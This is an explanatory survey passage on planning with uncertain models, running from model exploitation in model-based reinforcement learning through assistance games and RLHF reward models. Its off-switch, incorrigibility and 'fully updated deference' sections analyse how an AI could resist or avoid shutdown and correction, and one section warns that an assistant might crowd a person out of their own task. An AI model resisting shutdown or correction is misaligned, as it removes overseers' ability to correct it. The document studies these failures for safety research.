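Suppose an agent has one familiar plan worth 10, and its model predicts that value almost exactly. It also considers unfamiliar plans that are all worth nothing, and the model's predictions for these have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. With ten unfamiliar plans, at least one looks better than the familiar plan about 21 per cent of the time. With a hundred, this happens 90 per cent of the time, and the average value of the plan the agent chooses falls from about 8 to about 1.

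*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem model exploitation. It is a form of the optimizer's curse in which the errors are largest where there is the least data. Long plans make it worse because each prediction starts from the previously predicted state, so a small early error can lead the simulation into a region with no data.

An agent that keeps acting and refitting its model will correct some of these errors, but only by carrying out the plans it overrated. Doing so is mostly harmless in a simulator but may cause serious harm in a car.

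### Averaging over possible models

PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, averages over many possible models. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to all the functions that could have produced the data. Its predictions spread narrowly near the data and widely far from it. PILCO starts with random actions, fits the Gaussian process to the resulting data, and adjusts a controller to minimize the average predicted cost. It then runs the controller, adds the new data and repeats.

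Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, tested planning without the averaging on a simulated task, pushing a cart back and forth so that a hanging pendulum swings up and stays balanced. The full method learned the task 94.52 per cent of the time. When the planner used only the Gaussian process's mean prediction and ignored its uncertainty, it never learned the task.

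The certainty-equivalent version failed because random pushes almost never bring the pendulum near the top, so the early data did not cover that region. The mean model's long-range predictions were essentially arbitrary and did not come near the target. Small changes to the controller therefore did not change the predicted cost, so the optimizer could not find an improvement and got stuck. This failure differs from choosing a plan that only looks good.

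Averaging helped partly because PILCO's cost function levels off at 1 far from the target. If the function has a width of 1 and the predicted state is 3 units from the target with no uncertainty, the expected cost is 0.99. If the prediction has a variance of 4, the expected cost falls to 0.82, because the state might turn out to be near the target. When the predicted state is exactly on target, the same variance raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55. Minimizing average cost therefore makes the controller try actions with uncertain outcomes when it is doing badly and avoid them when it is doing well.

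On a real cart and pendulum, PILCO needed only 17.5 seconds of experience. In a separate task with obstacles, Deisenroth and colleagues added a penalty for collisions. The controller kept well away from obstacles while the model was uncertain, and it found paths around them without any collisions, even during training.

Gaussian processes require a lot of computation with large datasets and many dimensions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) replaced them with an ensemble of five neural networks. The method, PETS, trains each network on a different random resample of the data. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where there are plenty of data and to differ elsewhere. Each network also predicts the random variation in outcomes, which more data would not reduce. PETS simulates each candidate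 plan 20 times and averages the rewards. It then carries out the first action of the plan with the highest average and plans again.

Chua and colleagues compared four kinds of model on simulated tasks that included balancing a pole, moving a robot arm and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. PETS, which uses an ensemble of networks that each predict chance variation, performed best on every task except pole balancing. A single network that predicted chance variation generally came second. An ensemble of networks that each predicted only one outcome came third, and a single network that predicted only one outcome came last. Predicting chance variation helped at least as much as having several networks, so averaging over models explains only part of PETS's advantage over a single best guess. The single network that predicted only one outcome still learned something, so the zero per cent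 success rate of PILCO without its uncertainty doesn't apply to certainty-equivalent planning in general.

On the half-cheetah task, PETS also needed less experience than two leading methods that learn without a world model: an eighth as much as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as PPO.

A planner that averages over models can either keep the same model throughout a simulation or draw a new one at each step. In the earlier ten-step plan with an unknown reliability, drawing the reliability once and keeping it gives the correct 55 per cent chance of success. Drawing it again at each step gives 35 per cent, the same as using the mean. PILCO treats its uncertainty about the model as new noise at each step, and Deisenroth and colleagues warn that this can understate the uncertainty. Chua and colleagues tried both methods with PETS and found that the choice mattered much less than the type of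 model.

### Penalties for unfamiliar states

Averaging doesn't fully prevent model exploitation. If four networks correctly predict that a plan is worth nothing and a fifth wrongly predicts 100, the plan's average is 20, so the planner chooses it over a reliable plan worth 10. Correct posterior means would avoid this, but a handful of networks only crudely approximates a posterior.

The problem is most serious in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has to learn from existing records and can't collect more. Two methods published in 2020 use pessimism, scoring a plan below its average when it leads to unfamiliar situations.

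*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward at each step, replacing r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example with a hundred worthless plans, subtracting 5 from the predicted value of each unfamiliar plan reduces the chance of choosing one from 90 per cent to about 13 per cent, and subtracting 10 reduces it to 0.3 per cent. But a penalty of 5 would usually also rule out an unfamiliar plan that is really worth 14.

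Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error, a policy's penalized return in the model is at most its real return. The learned policy's real return is then at least that of any other policy minus twice that other policy's total penalty. In practice, they set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. This choice of u has no such guarantee, and it also penalizes outcomes that vary by chance, even when the model predicts the variation correctly.

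The MOPO paper compares MOPO with MBPO, the planner it extends by adding a penalty. The table shows some of the results on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-expert" data combine expert records with weaker ones.

| Task | Data | No penalty (MBPO) | Penalty (MOPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 9.7 | 63.3 |
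| Walker | Medium-expert | 7.6 | 44.6 |
| Hopper | Medium | 4.9 | 28.0 |
| Half-cheetah | Random | 30.7 | 35.4 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 56.0 | 23.7 |

MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12 datasets, averaging about 37 compared with 24, though scores varied widely between training runs. On the other dataset, the penalty cut the score by more than half, and imitating the recorded actions scored 111.9, far better than either planner.

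An agent trained with a penalty can still do more than copy its data. In one test, Yu and colleagues gave the planners records of a half-cheetah running and rewarded them for making it jump. The best run in the records scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO averaged 2,971 and MOPO averaged 4,017.

MOReL uses a cutoff instead. If two of its four networks predict results for an action that differ by more than a set amount, the simulation moves to a state called HALT, where the agent gets a large negative reward forever. Yu and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets an agent pass briefly through unfamiliar states to reach better ones, which MOReL's cutoff prevents.

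Kidambi and colleagues also trained a planner with no safeguards on the same data. At first it did about as well as earlier offline methods. After a few hundred rounds of improving its policy in the model, its real performance fell sharply on three of the four tasks, while MOReL's rose almost steadily. This is clearer evidence of model exploitation than PILCO's zero per cent, because the agent got worse at the task as it optimized further.

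Neither method can make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on records of random behaviour instead of records from a half-trained policy, its half-cheetah score fell from 6,028 to 2,698. They also proved that if the best policy visits states missing from the data, every offline method must lose some value in the worst case, and that MOReL's loss is close to the smallest possible. The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same mistake, because they learn from overlapping data. They then agree, so the agent receives no penalty for the error.

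### When one fitted model is enough

Much of this trouble comes from gaps in the data. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019), Agarwal, Kakade and Yang study an agent that can sample any action in any state any number of times. It estimates each transition probability from the samples, then finds the best policy for the fitted model without allowing for errors in the estimates. They prove that this certainty-equivalent method is minimax optimal, which means that no other method can guarantee a substantially better policy in the worst case from the same number of samples.

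As with linear systems, acting on a best guess works well once the estimates are good. The guarantee is for average reward, and it requires data on every action in every state. A self-driving car can't meet that condition because it would have to collect samples of crashes.

Planning over a shorter horizon can also make up for a poor model. Suppose each step of a plan succeeds with probability 0.9, but the model estimates 0.95. The model then overstates the plan's chance of success by a factor of about 1.3 for a five-step plan and about 3 for a 20-step plan. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues prove in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when the model comes from limited data, planning over a shorter horizon can produce a better policy than planning over the true horizon. If the model is exact, the only benefit of a shorter horizon is less computation, and the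 plan may be worse.

PETS showed a related effect, in which long horizons hurt planners that used a single predicted outcome but had little effect on those that simulated a spread of outcomes. In the distant future, the simulated outcomes were so spread out that they hardly affected the choice of action. But a short horizon also makes a planner ignore harm that arrives late, so a planner that looks five steps ahead gives no weight to damage that appears on the sixth.

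### Hidden information at test time

An agent's uncertainty can change which kind of policy is best, as well as which plan. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that feeds otters. It trains in a few zoos, each with a hand-drawn map of where the otters live. The robot can follow the map straight to the otters or look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time. It can learn to read the training maps perfectly, so training teaches it to rely on maps. If it misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps in new zoos, it would do better to look through the windows.

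In a fully observed task, the agent can see everything it needs to choose the best action. The otter task is fully observed because the map always shows where the otters are. But the robot hasn't seen enough maps to read a new one reliably, so in a new zoo the otters' location is in effect hidden. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a game in which someone draws a world from the agent's posterior at the start of each episode and doesn't tell the agent which one. If the agent's prior is correct, a policy's average score in this game equals its expected score in the new situation. The best policy can therefore include hedging and gathering information, even though neither would help an agent that knew which world it was in.

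Their experiment used a guessing game with pictures of clothing. The agent sees one picture and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again, up to 20 times. A correct guess loses no points and ends the game.

Suppose the agent gives a picture a 60 per cent chance of being a sneaker, 30 per cent a sandal and 10 per cent an ankle boot. A certainty-equivalent agent guesses "sneaker". If that is wrong, it guesses "sneaker" again, because its policy depends only on the picture, which hasn't changed. It has a 40 per cent chance of making 20 wrong guesses, for an average of 8. An agent that tries the labels from most to least likely makes one wrong guess if the picture shows a sandal and two if it shows a boot, for an average of 0.5.

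An agent with no memory can't work through a list of guesses in order, but it can guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should choose each guess with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, which here gives about 47, 33 and 19 per cent. It then makes about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. If the game allowed only one guess, "sneaker" would be the best choice, and the certainty-equivalent agent would do as well as possible.

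Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 10,000 pictures. It repeated its wrong guesses on new pictures, as the theory predicts. Two variants that changed their guess after a mistake did better on them, although all three did equally well in training.

The action that is best on average may not be the best action in any world the agent considers possible. In the folder example, asking the owner is not the best action for either kind of folder, but it does best on average. An agent that works out the best action for each possible world and then chooses among those actions will never ask. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. They also prove that a policy can be optimal with 99 per cent probability and still do worse on average than random actions, if it does badly enough in the remaining 1 per cent of cases.

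Exact planning over a posterior takes too much computation for all but the smallest problems, so Ghosh and colleagues tested an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of a video game's training levels and penalizes each for disagreeing with a combined policy. With 200 training levels per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, further training made PPO worse on new levels than the random policy it started from, a decline that LEEP avoided.

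### Planning in one randomly drawn model

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, is a less computationally demanding way to use a posterior. The agent draws one model at random from the posterior, finds the best policy for it, and follows that policy for an episode. It then updates the posterior with what happened and draws again. Each round of planning takes no more computation than certainty equivalence, because the agent still treats one model as true.

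The random draw solves the problem of the machine with two settings, where a certainty-equivalent controller stopped trying the better one after some bad luck. Suppose the first setting is known to work half the time and the second has worked in 3 of 10 trials. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is an 11 per cent chance that the second setting is better, so posterior sampling tries it next with that probability. If its true success rate is 80 per cent, the new results soon raise the estimate. If it is worse than the first, the agent tries it less and less often as the chance that it is better shrinks.

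Posterior sampling works well when mistakes are small and the agent will have many chances to use what it learns, but it doesn't protect against a single serious mistake. In the folder example, the agent draws the "scratch" model 90 per cent of the time and deletes the folder, for an average payoff of −8.2. Like the certainty-equivalent agent, it never asks the owner.

The guessing game has the same problem. If the agent draws one label and keeps it for the whole game, it averages 10.8 wrong guesses, which is worse than repeating the most likely label. If it updates and draws again after each mistake, the average falls to about 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues note that posterior sampling accepts early losses to do well in the long run, which is a poor strategy for an agent that has only one episode.

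### World models in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners use much larger models, including ones that learn from video, but the main ways of handling model error are similar. *World Models* (2026), a survey, covers averaging over outcomes, ensembles, pessimistic planning and fixed safety limits. Many of these systems average only over the randomness their model predicts. A planner can simulate hundreds of random futures and still be certainty-equivalent if they all come from one model that it treats as correct.

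*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty, earlier used on simulated animals, to real robots. It combines the penalty with PPO to train controllers from recorded data, subtracting more reward where the world model's predictions are less certain.

A model used for autonomous driving is hard to correct through experience. *SAFER* (2026) contrasts methods that keep a planner where its model is reliable with methods that explore where the model is uncertain, and notes that exploring in driving means failing. It instead produces the failures offline, has an expert annotate them, and repeatedly refits the model on the states the planner reaches.

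*When World Models Lie* (2026) provides the most direct test of safety. It studies a safety filter, a program that uses a world model to check a robot's actions. The filter continually estimates how wrong its model's predictions have been and plans for the worst outcome within that margin. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will stop half a metre from a person, but its recent predictions have been off by up to 0.7 metres. This filter would block the action, whereas one that relied on the best guess would allow it. In simulations and on real hardware, the filter was safer than existing methods. But it has no formal guarantee, and its margin widens only after the model has started making mistakes, so the first large error may get through.

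A planner's failures may not all come from its model. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides the failure rate into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate any planner could achieve with the same model, scoring rule and computing budget, and search error is the rest. If a system's own planner fails 40 per cent of the time and another planner fails 25 per cent of the time under those same conditions, at least 15 percentage points are search error. Designers could reduce that error by changing the planner rather than the model.

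*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review, separates two further faults. In the first, the model correctly marks a prediction as unreliable, but the planner uses it as if it were certain. A better model would not help, because the planner does not take the uncertainty into account. In the second, the predictions are accurate but the objective leaves out something that matters. For example, a delivery robot whose objective covers only speed may correctly predict that it will knock over a child's bicycle, and more caution about uncertain predictions will not make it go around.

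## An agent unsure of its goal that can ask or be switched off

Designers may leave something important out of a robot's objective. They can guard against this by having the robot treat the objective as unknown. The robot can then use what people do as evidence about what they want, and it may have a reason to let them stop it.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple version of this idea. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the same as the person's, so it gains nothing merely from staying on.

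Suppose the action is worth 4 with probability 0.75 and −6 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 1.5 on average. If the robot waits, a rational person who knows U allows the action when it is worth 4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average.

In general, waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], while the robot can get at most max(E[U], 0) by deciding alone. Waiting is never worse, because choosing after learning U is at least as good as choosing before. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The calculation is the same as for asking the folder's owner, except that here asking loses no utility and the robot could prevent the person from answering.

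Waiting is better only if the person is more likely to stop bad actions than good ones. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of U, waiting would average 0.75, and the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that models a person's decisions as random in this way has a reason to disable its off switch.

A certainty-equivalent robot treats the likeliest value, 4, as true, so it calculates that waiting and acting are both worth 4. Waiting then has no advantage, and any chance of human error makes it worse than acting. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident, assuming the person makes the wrong choice equally often for good and bad actions.

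| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, no errors | Waiting, 10% errors | Error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.55 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 3.50 | 3.80 | 3.39 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | 3.56 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. When β is 2, the person wrongly stops the good action 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 5 per cent of the time, and the average payoff from waiting in the original example is 2.57.

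If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is σ²s − |μ|c, where s is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot is very uncertain and the person responds strongly to the action's value. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

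Making the robot as uncertain as possible for the sake of safety also makes it less useful. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Too much uncertainty made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The robot may also know something that the person doesn't. For example, if a robot detects a fire behind a window but can't tell the person about it, the person may see the robot about to break the glass and switch it off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such private information and, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), finds that even a robot with the same goals as the person may resist shutdown.

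### Treating a written reward as evidence

The off-switch game leaves the source of the robot's uncertainty unexplained. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) derive that uncertainty from the reward function a designer has written. They treat this function as evidence about the reward the designer intended, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

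In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. Her training maps contain dirt, grass and targets. The robot is later used somewhere with lava, which her reward function doesn't penalize because she never thought of it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through the lava.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If the intended reward has weights w, the probability of writing a particular reward is proportional to exp(β w · φ), where φ describes the average behaviour that the written reward produces in training, such as the time spent on grass, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a posterior over w from the written reward. Since the training maps contain no lava, every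 possible weight for lava explains the written reward equally well. The robot therefore learns how much the designer dislikes grass, but its beliefs about lava don't change.

An exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. A faster approximation solves only one, to find the best behaviour for the written reward in training. It then treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and infers the expert's goals.

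A robot can have a posterior over rewards and still walk into the lava. Suppose crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10. The mean is 0, so a robot that averages over the posterior treats lava as harmless, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of possible rewards from the posterior and choose the route that scores best in the worst case. Crossing a square of lava then scores −10, so the robot goes around if the detour lowers its score by less than 10.

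Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change which route scores highest, but adding different constants to different functions can change which function gives a route its lowest score. If the designers give one option a score of 0 under every possible reward function, the robot will choose another option only if it scores above 0 under all of them. The reference point therefore determines what the robot does when it is unsure. Of the three reference points the researchers tried, the average behaviour in training worked best. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast host Daniel Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely because of these arbitrary constants, and concluded that designers have to specify what a robot should do when it doesn't know what to do.

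The experiments used small grid maps, with no lava in the training maps and lava on 5 per cent of the squares in the test maps. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as a target. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors detected. In harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square instead of a terrain label.

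The cautious robot entered lava in a much smaller share of runs than the literal one. It did about as well when the designer based the reward on raw measurements as when the robot had terrain labels. Both robots did much worse when the designer based the reward on a terrain classifier's output, because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava square for a target. The main comparison didn't include a robot that averaged over the posterior, so it doesn't separate the benefit of inference from that of pessimism. But Hadfield-Menell told Filan that averaging would do little better than following the written reward.

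Like MOPO's penalty, pessimism also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask designers follow-up questions. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) tried to make caution depend less on the designer. Their algorithm estimates its uncertainty about the reward without any task-specific safety information, then uses that estimate to find a policy that is robust across the possible rewards. They tested it on a series of tasks in which the cautious behaviour became less and less obvious.

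### Learning and acting as one problem

In the lava experiments, the robot finished learning about the reward before it started to move. Many systems do the same: they collect human feedback, fit a reward function to it, and then optimize that function. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three assumptions behind this approach: the robot's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

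Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, compared the two approaches. They showed that if the person follows a fixed policy, the robot faces a planning problem in which part of the state, the person's goal, is hidden. Its best policy takes account of both what an action achieves and what the robot will learn, as in dual control. They described three behaviours that assistance can produce and separate reward learning can't:

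- The robot makes plans that depend on later feedback. For example, a kitchen robot can make pastry before it knows whether the person wants an apple or a cherry pie.
- It asks only questions that affect its next decisions. If there are no cherries in the house, it doesn't ask whether the person likes them.
- It learns from ordinary actions as well as from formal feedback. If the person starts peeling apples, the robot can infer which pie to make.

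*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) likewise argues that an assistant that learns while helping can reduce the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

The person can help by choosing actions that teach the robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why watching someone pursue a goal may not be enough. Suppose a robot thinks a guest is equally likely to want only tea or to like tea and coffee equally. If the guest takes tea, the probability that they want only tea rises to two in three. That choice can't raise it further, even if the guest always chooses perfectly, because someone who likes both would also take tea half the time. A guest who wants only tea and knows that the robot is learning might push the coffee away to show that they don't want it.

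Such signals only work if the robot interprets them correctly. Hadfield-Menell (2021) found in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that teaching can be much more efficient than imitation-based methods. But he also found that when people use their actions purely as signals, the robot can perform arbitrarily badly if it decodes them differently from how people meant them.

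### AssistanceZero

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for many possible goals and predict how the person will respond. Earlier studies mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

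Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, but the assistant placed most blocks incorrectly early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next action and the probability that the goal has each type of block at each location. The search simulates actions by both the person and the assistant, averaging the reward over the goal probabilities and updating them after each simulated human action.

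Suppose the assistant estimates a 60 per cent chance that a location should hold a brick and a 40 per cent chance that it should stay empty. Placing a brick now earns 0.2 points on average. If the person's next move will reveal the answer, waiting earns an average of 0.6, before subtracting the penalty for delay. The search can therefore find that waiting is worthwhile.

The table shows results with simulated people on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. One simulated person imitated recorded human players, and the other combined imitation with planning.

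| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
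| Imitation and planning | Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The best PPO version was rewarded only for what it built itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous because it may encourage the assistant to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself. A version of AssistanceZero with no memory of earlier moves contributed nothing useful, which fits the idea that the assistant has to gather evidence about the goal over time.

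In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When a participant removed a misplaced block, AssistanceZero often removed others like it. The study doesn't show that assistance games do better than full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test that method, partly because people would struggle to judge single moves.

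Training took far more computation than running the finished assistant. Over 500 rounds, AssistanceZero collected about 8.2 million steps of play with 100 simulations per step, or roughly 800 million simulations. The best PPO version used 4.9 million steps and no search. During play, one GeForce 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, could run about 20 simulations per move in real time, but the trained network did just as well without search.

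Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues later sought guarantees about how fast such an assistant can learn. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. The person sees a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which sees only the person's actions. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, and measures the assistant's losses against the best joint strategy in hindsight.

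### When the robot has the wrong set of goals

AssistanceZero started with the correct assumption that the goal was an arrangement of blocks, and it trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a programming error gives the robot the wrong set of possible rewards.

In Carey's game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which value is correct and recommends an action. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate 54 instead of −50. The robot is still uncertain about the person's goal, but it prefers the risky action whatever the person recommends, because both 2 and 54 are better than 1.

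The risky action is disastrous in half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the total, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other cases raise it by at most 1.45, so the robot does more harm than good even with perfect advice. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it.

Carey then supposes that programmers force the robot to shut down on command. The person can now recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that starts the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But the robot will avoid the switch if it can still reach its goal. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down, so the person gains nothing. Giving the robot the reward it would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly increases it. Carey recommends a simple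 shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that works even when other parts of the system are wrong.

The off-switch theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about a similar problem in his work with Smitha Milli, which studied a robot that repeatedly receives orders and may override them. When the robot knew every feature of the world that mattered to the person, overriding some orders produced better results than always obeying. When it was missing enough features, it could disobey in the first round and become confidently wrong. Irrelevant extra features did little harm, because the robot eventually learned to ignore them. He concluded that a robot should weigh up whether to obey only when its designers have good reason to think they have identified the relevant features, and should otherwise defer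 for a long initial period.

### When nothing is left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that uncertainty about its goal won't make a sufficiently capable AI accept shutdown, even if its code runs exactly as written. The article *updated deference* calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

Suppose an AI considers three goals equally likely, and achieving the right one is worth 1. People know the right goal, but without the AI they would achieve only 0.6. The AI starts to pursue one goal, and people reach for the off switch. It infers that its guess was wrong. Guessing between the other two would achieve 0.5 on average, so letting people take over is better. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows the right goal, and then pursue it to achieve close to 1. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown.

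In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information, so the robot cannot learn more after disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide whether to act.

An AI that believed it could learn nothing about the goal from human behaviour would have no reason to defer, so designers can't preserve deference by blocking that learning. The AI defers only because it expects people to do well by the true goal, and if they do, their behaviour reveals what the goal is. Uncertainty that can never be resolved doesn't help either. Once the AI expects to learn nothing more, it can average the remaining possible reward functions into one and optimize that, as a certainty-equivalent agent would.

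If the AI's final estimate is right, people no longer need the switch. The AI is dangerous when none of the goals it considers is what people want, because it will still resist correction.

Stuart Russell, who helped develop assistance games, replied to this argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that quotes both sides. He said that an AI would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability. Even then, people would probably be far better off with an AI that optimized a goal giving them 99.9 per cent of the possible value than without it. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so if observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the AI has a reason to ask permission.

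Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop learning before it is certain of its goal. It stops when more information isn't worth the effort of getting it, and the average of the goals it still considers possible might be far from what people value. A perfect learning rule would make the off switch unnecessary, but if the programmers left one line out of the rule, the AI wouldn't let them add it later.

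Both sides accept that an AI with a fixed, wrong goal would resist shutdown, but they disagree about how likely designers are to build an AI that ends up with such a goal. Russell's 99.9 per cent refers to the value people receive, which can be much lower even when the AI's goal includes almost everything they care about. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete account of people's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses.

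Hadfield-Menell told Filan that people's preferences may also change, in which case the AI would always have more to learn. That could give it a reason to keep observing people, but it can do that without letting them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell also said that designing systems to become fully rational optimizers in the long run is probably a mistake.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of fixed utilities that guarantees an AI accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* describes the approach as lexicographic, meaning that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. The guarantee doesn't require the AI to be uncertain about people's preferences, so it still holds when the AI has nothing left to learn about them. But designers still have to specify the highest-ranked goals correctly,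 including what counts as a working off switch.

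## Training a language model against a single reward model

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unlike an assistance game, RLHF separates learning what people want from acting on it. Developers first use people's judgements to fit one reward model, a learned function that scores a response by predicting how much people will approve of it. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

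### From comparisons to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard pipeline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, and train it to imitate good responses that people have written. Annotators then choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, which is often easier than writing an ideal response. In one example, the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One response is Jacob Zuma, and the other is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a suggestion to check a recent source. The annotator prefers the second.

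To turn these choices into scores, developers usually assume that an annotator prefers response A to response B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Under this assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, annotators prefer A 73 per cent of the time if it scores 1 point more than B, and 95 per cent of the time if it scores 3 points more. Developers then fit the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

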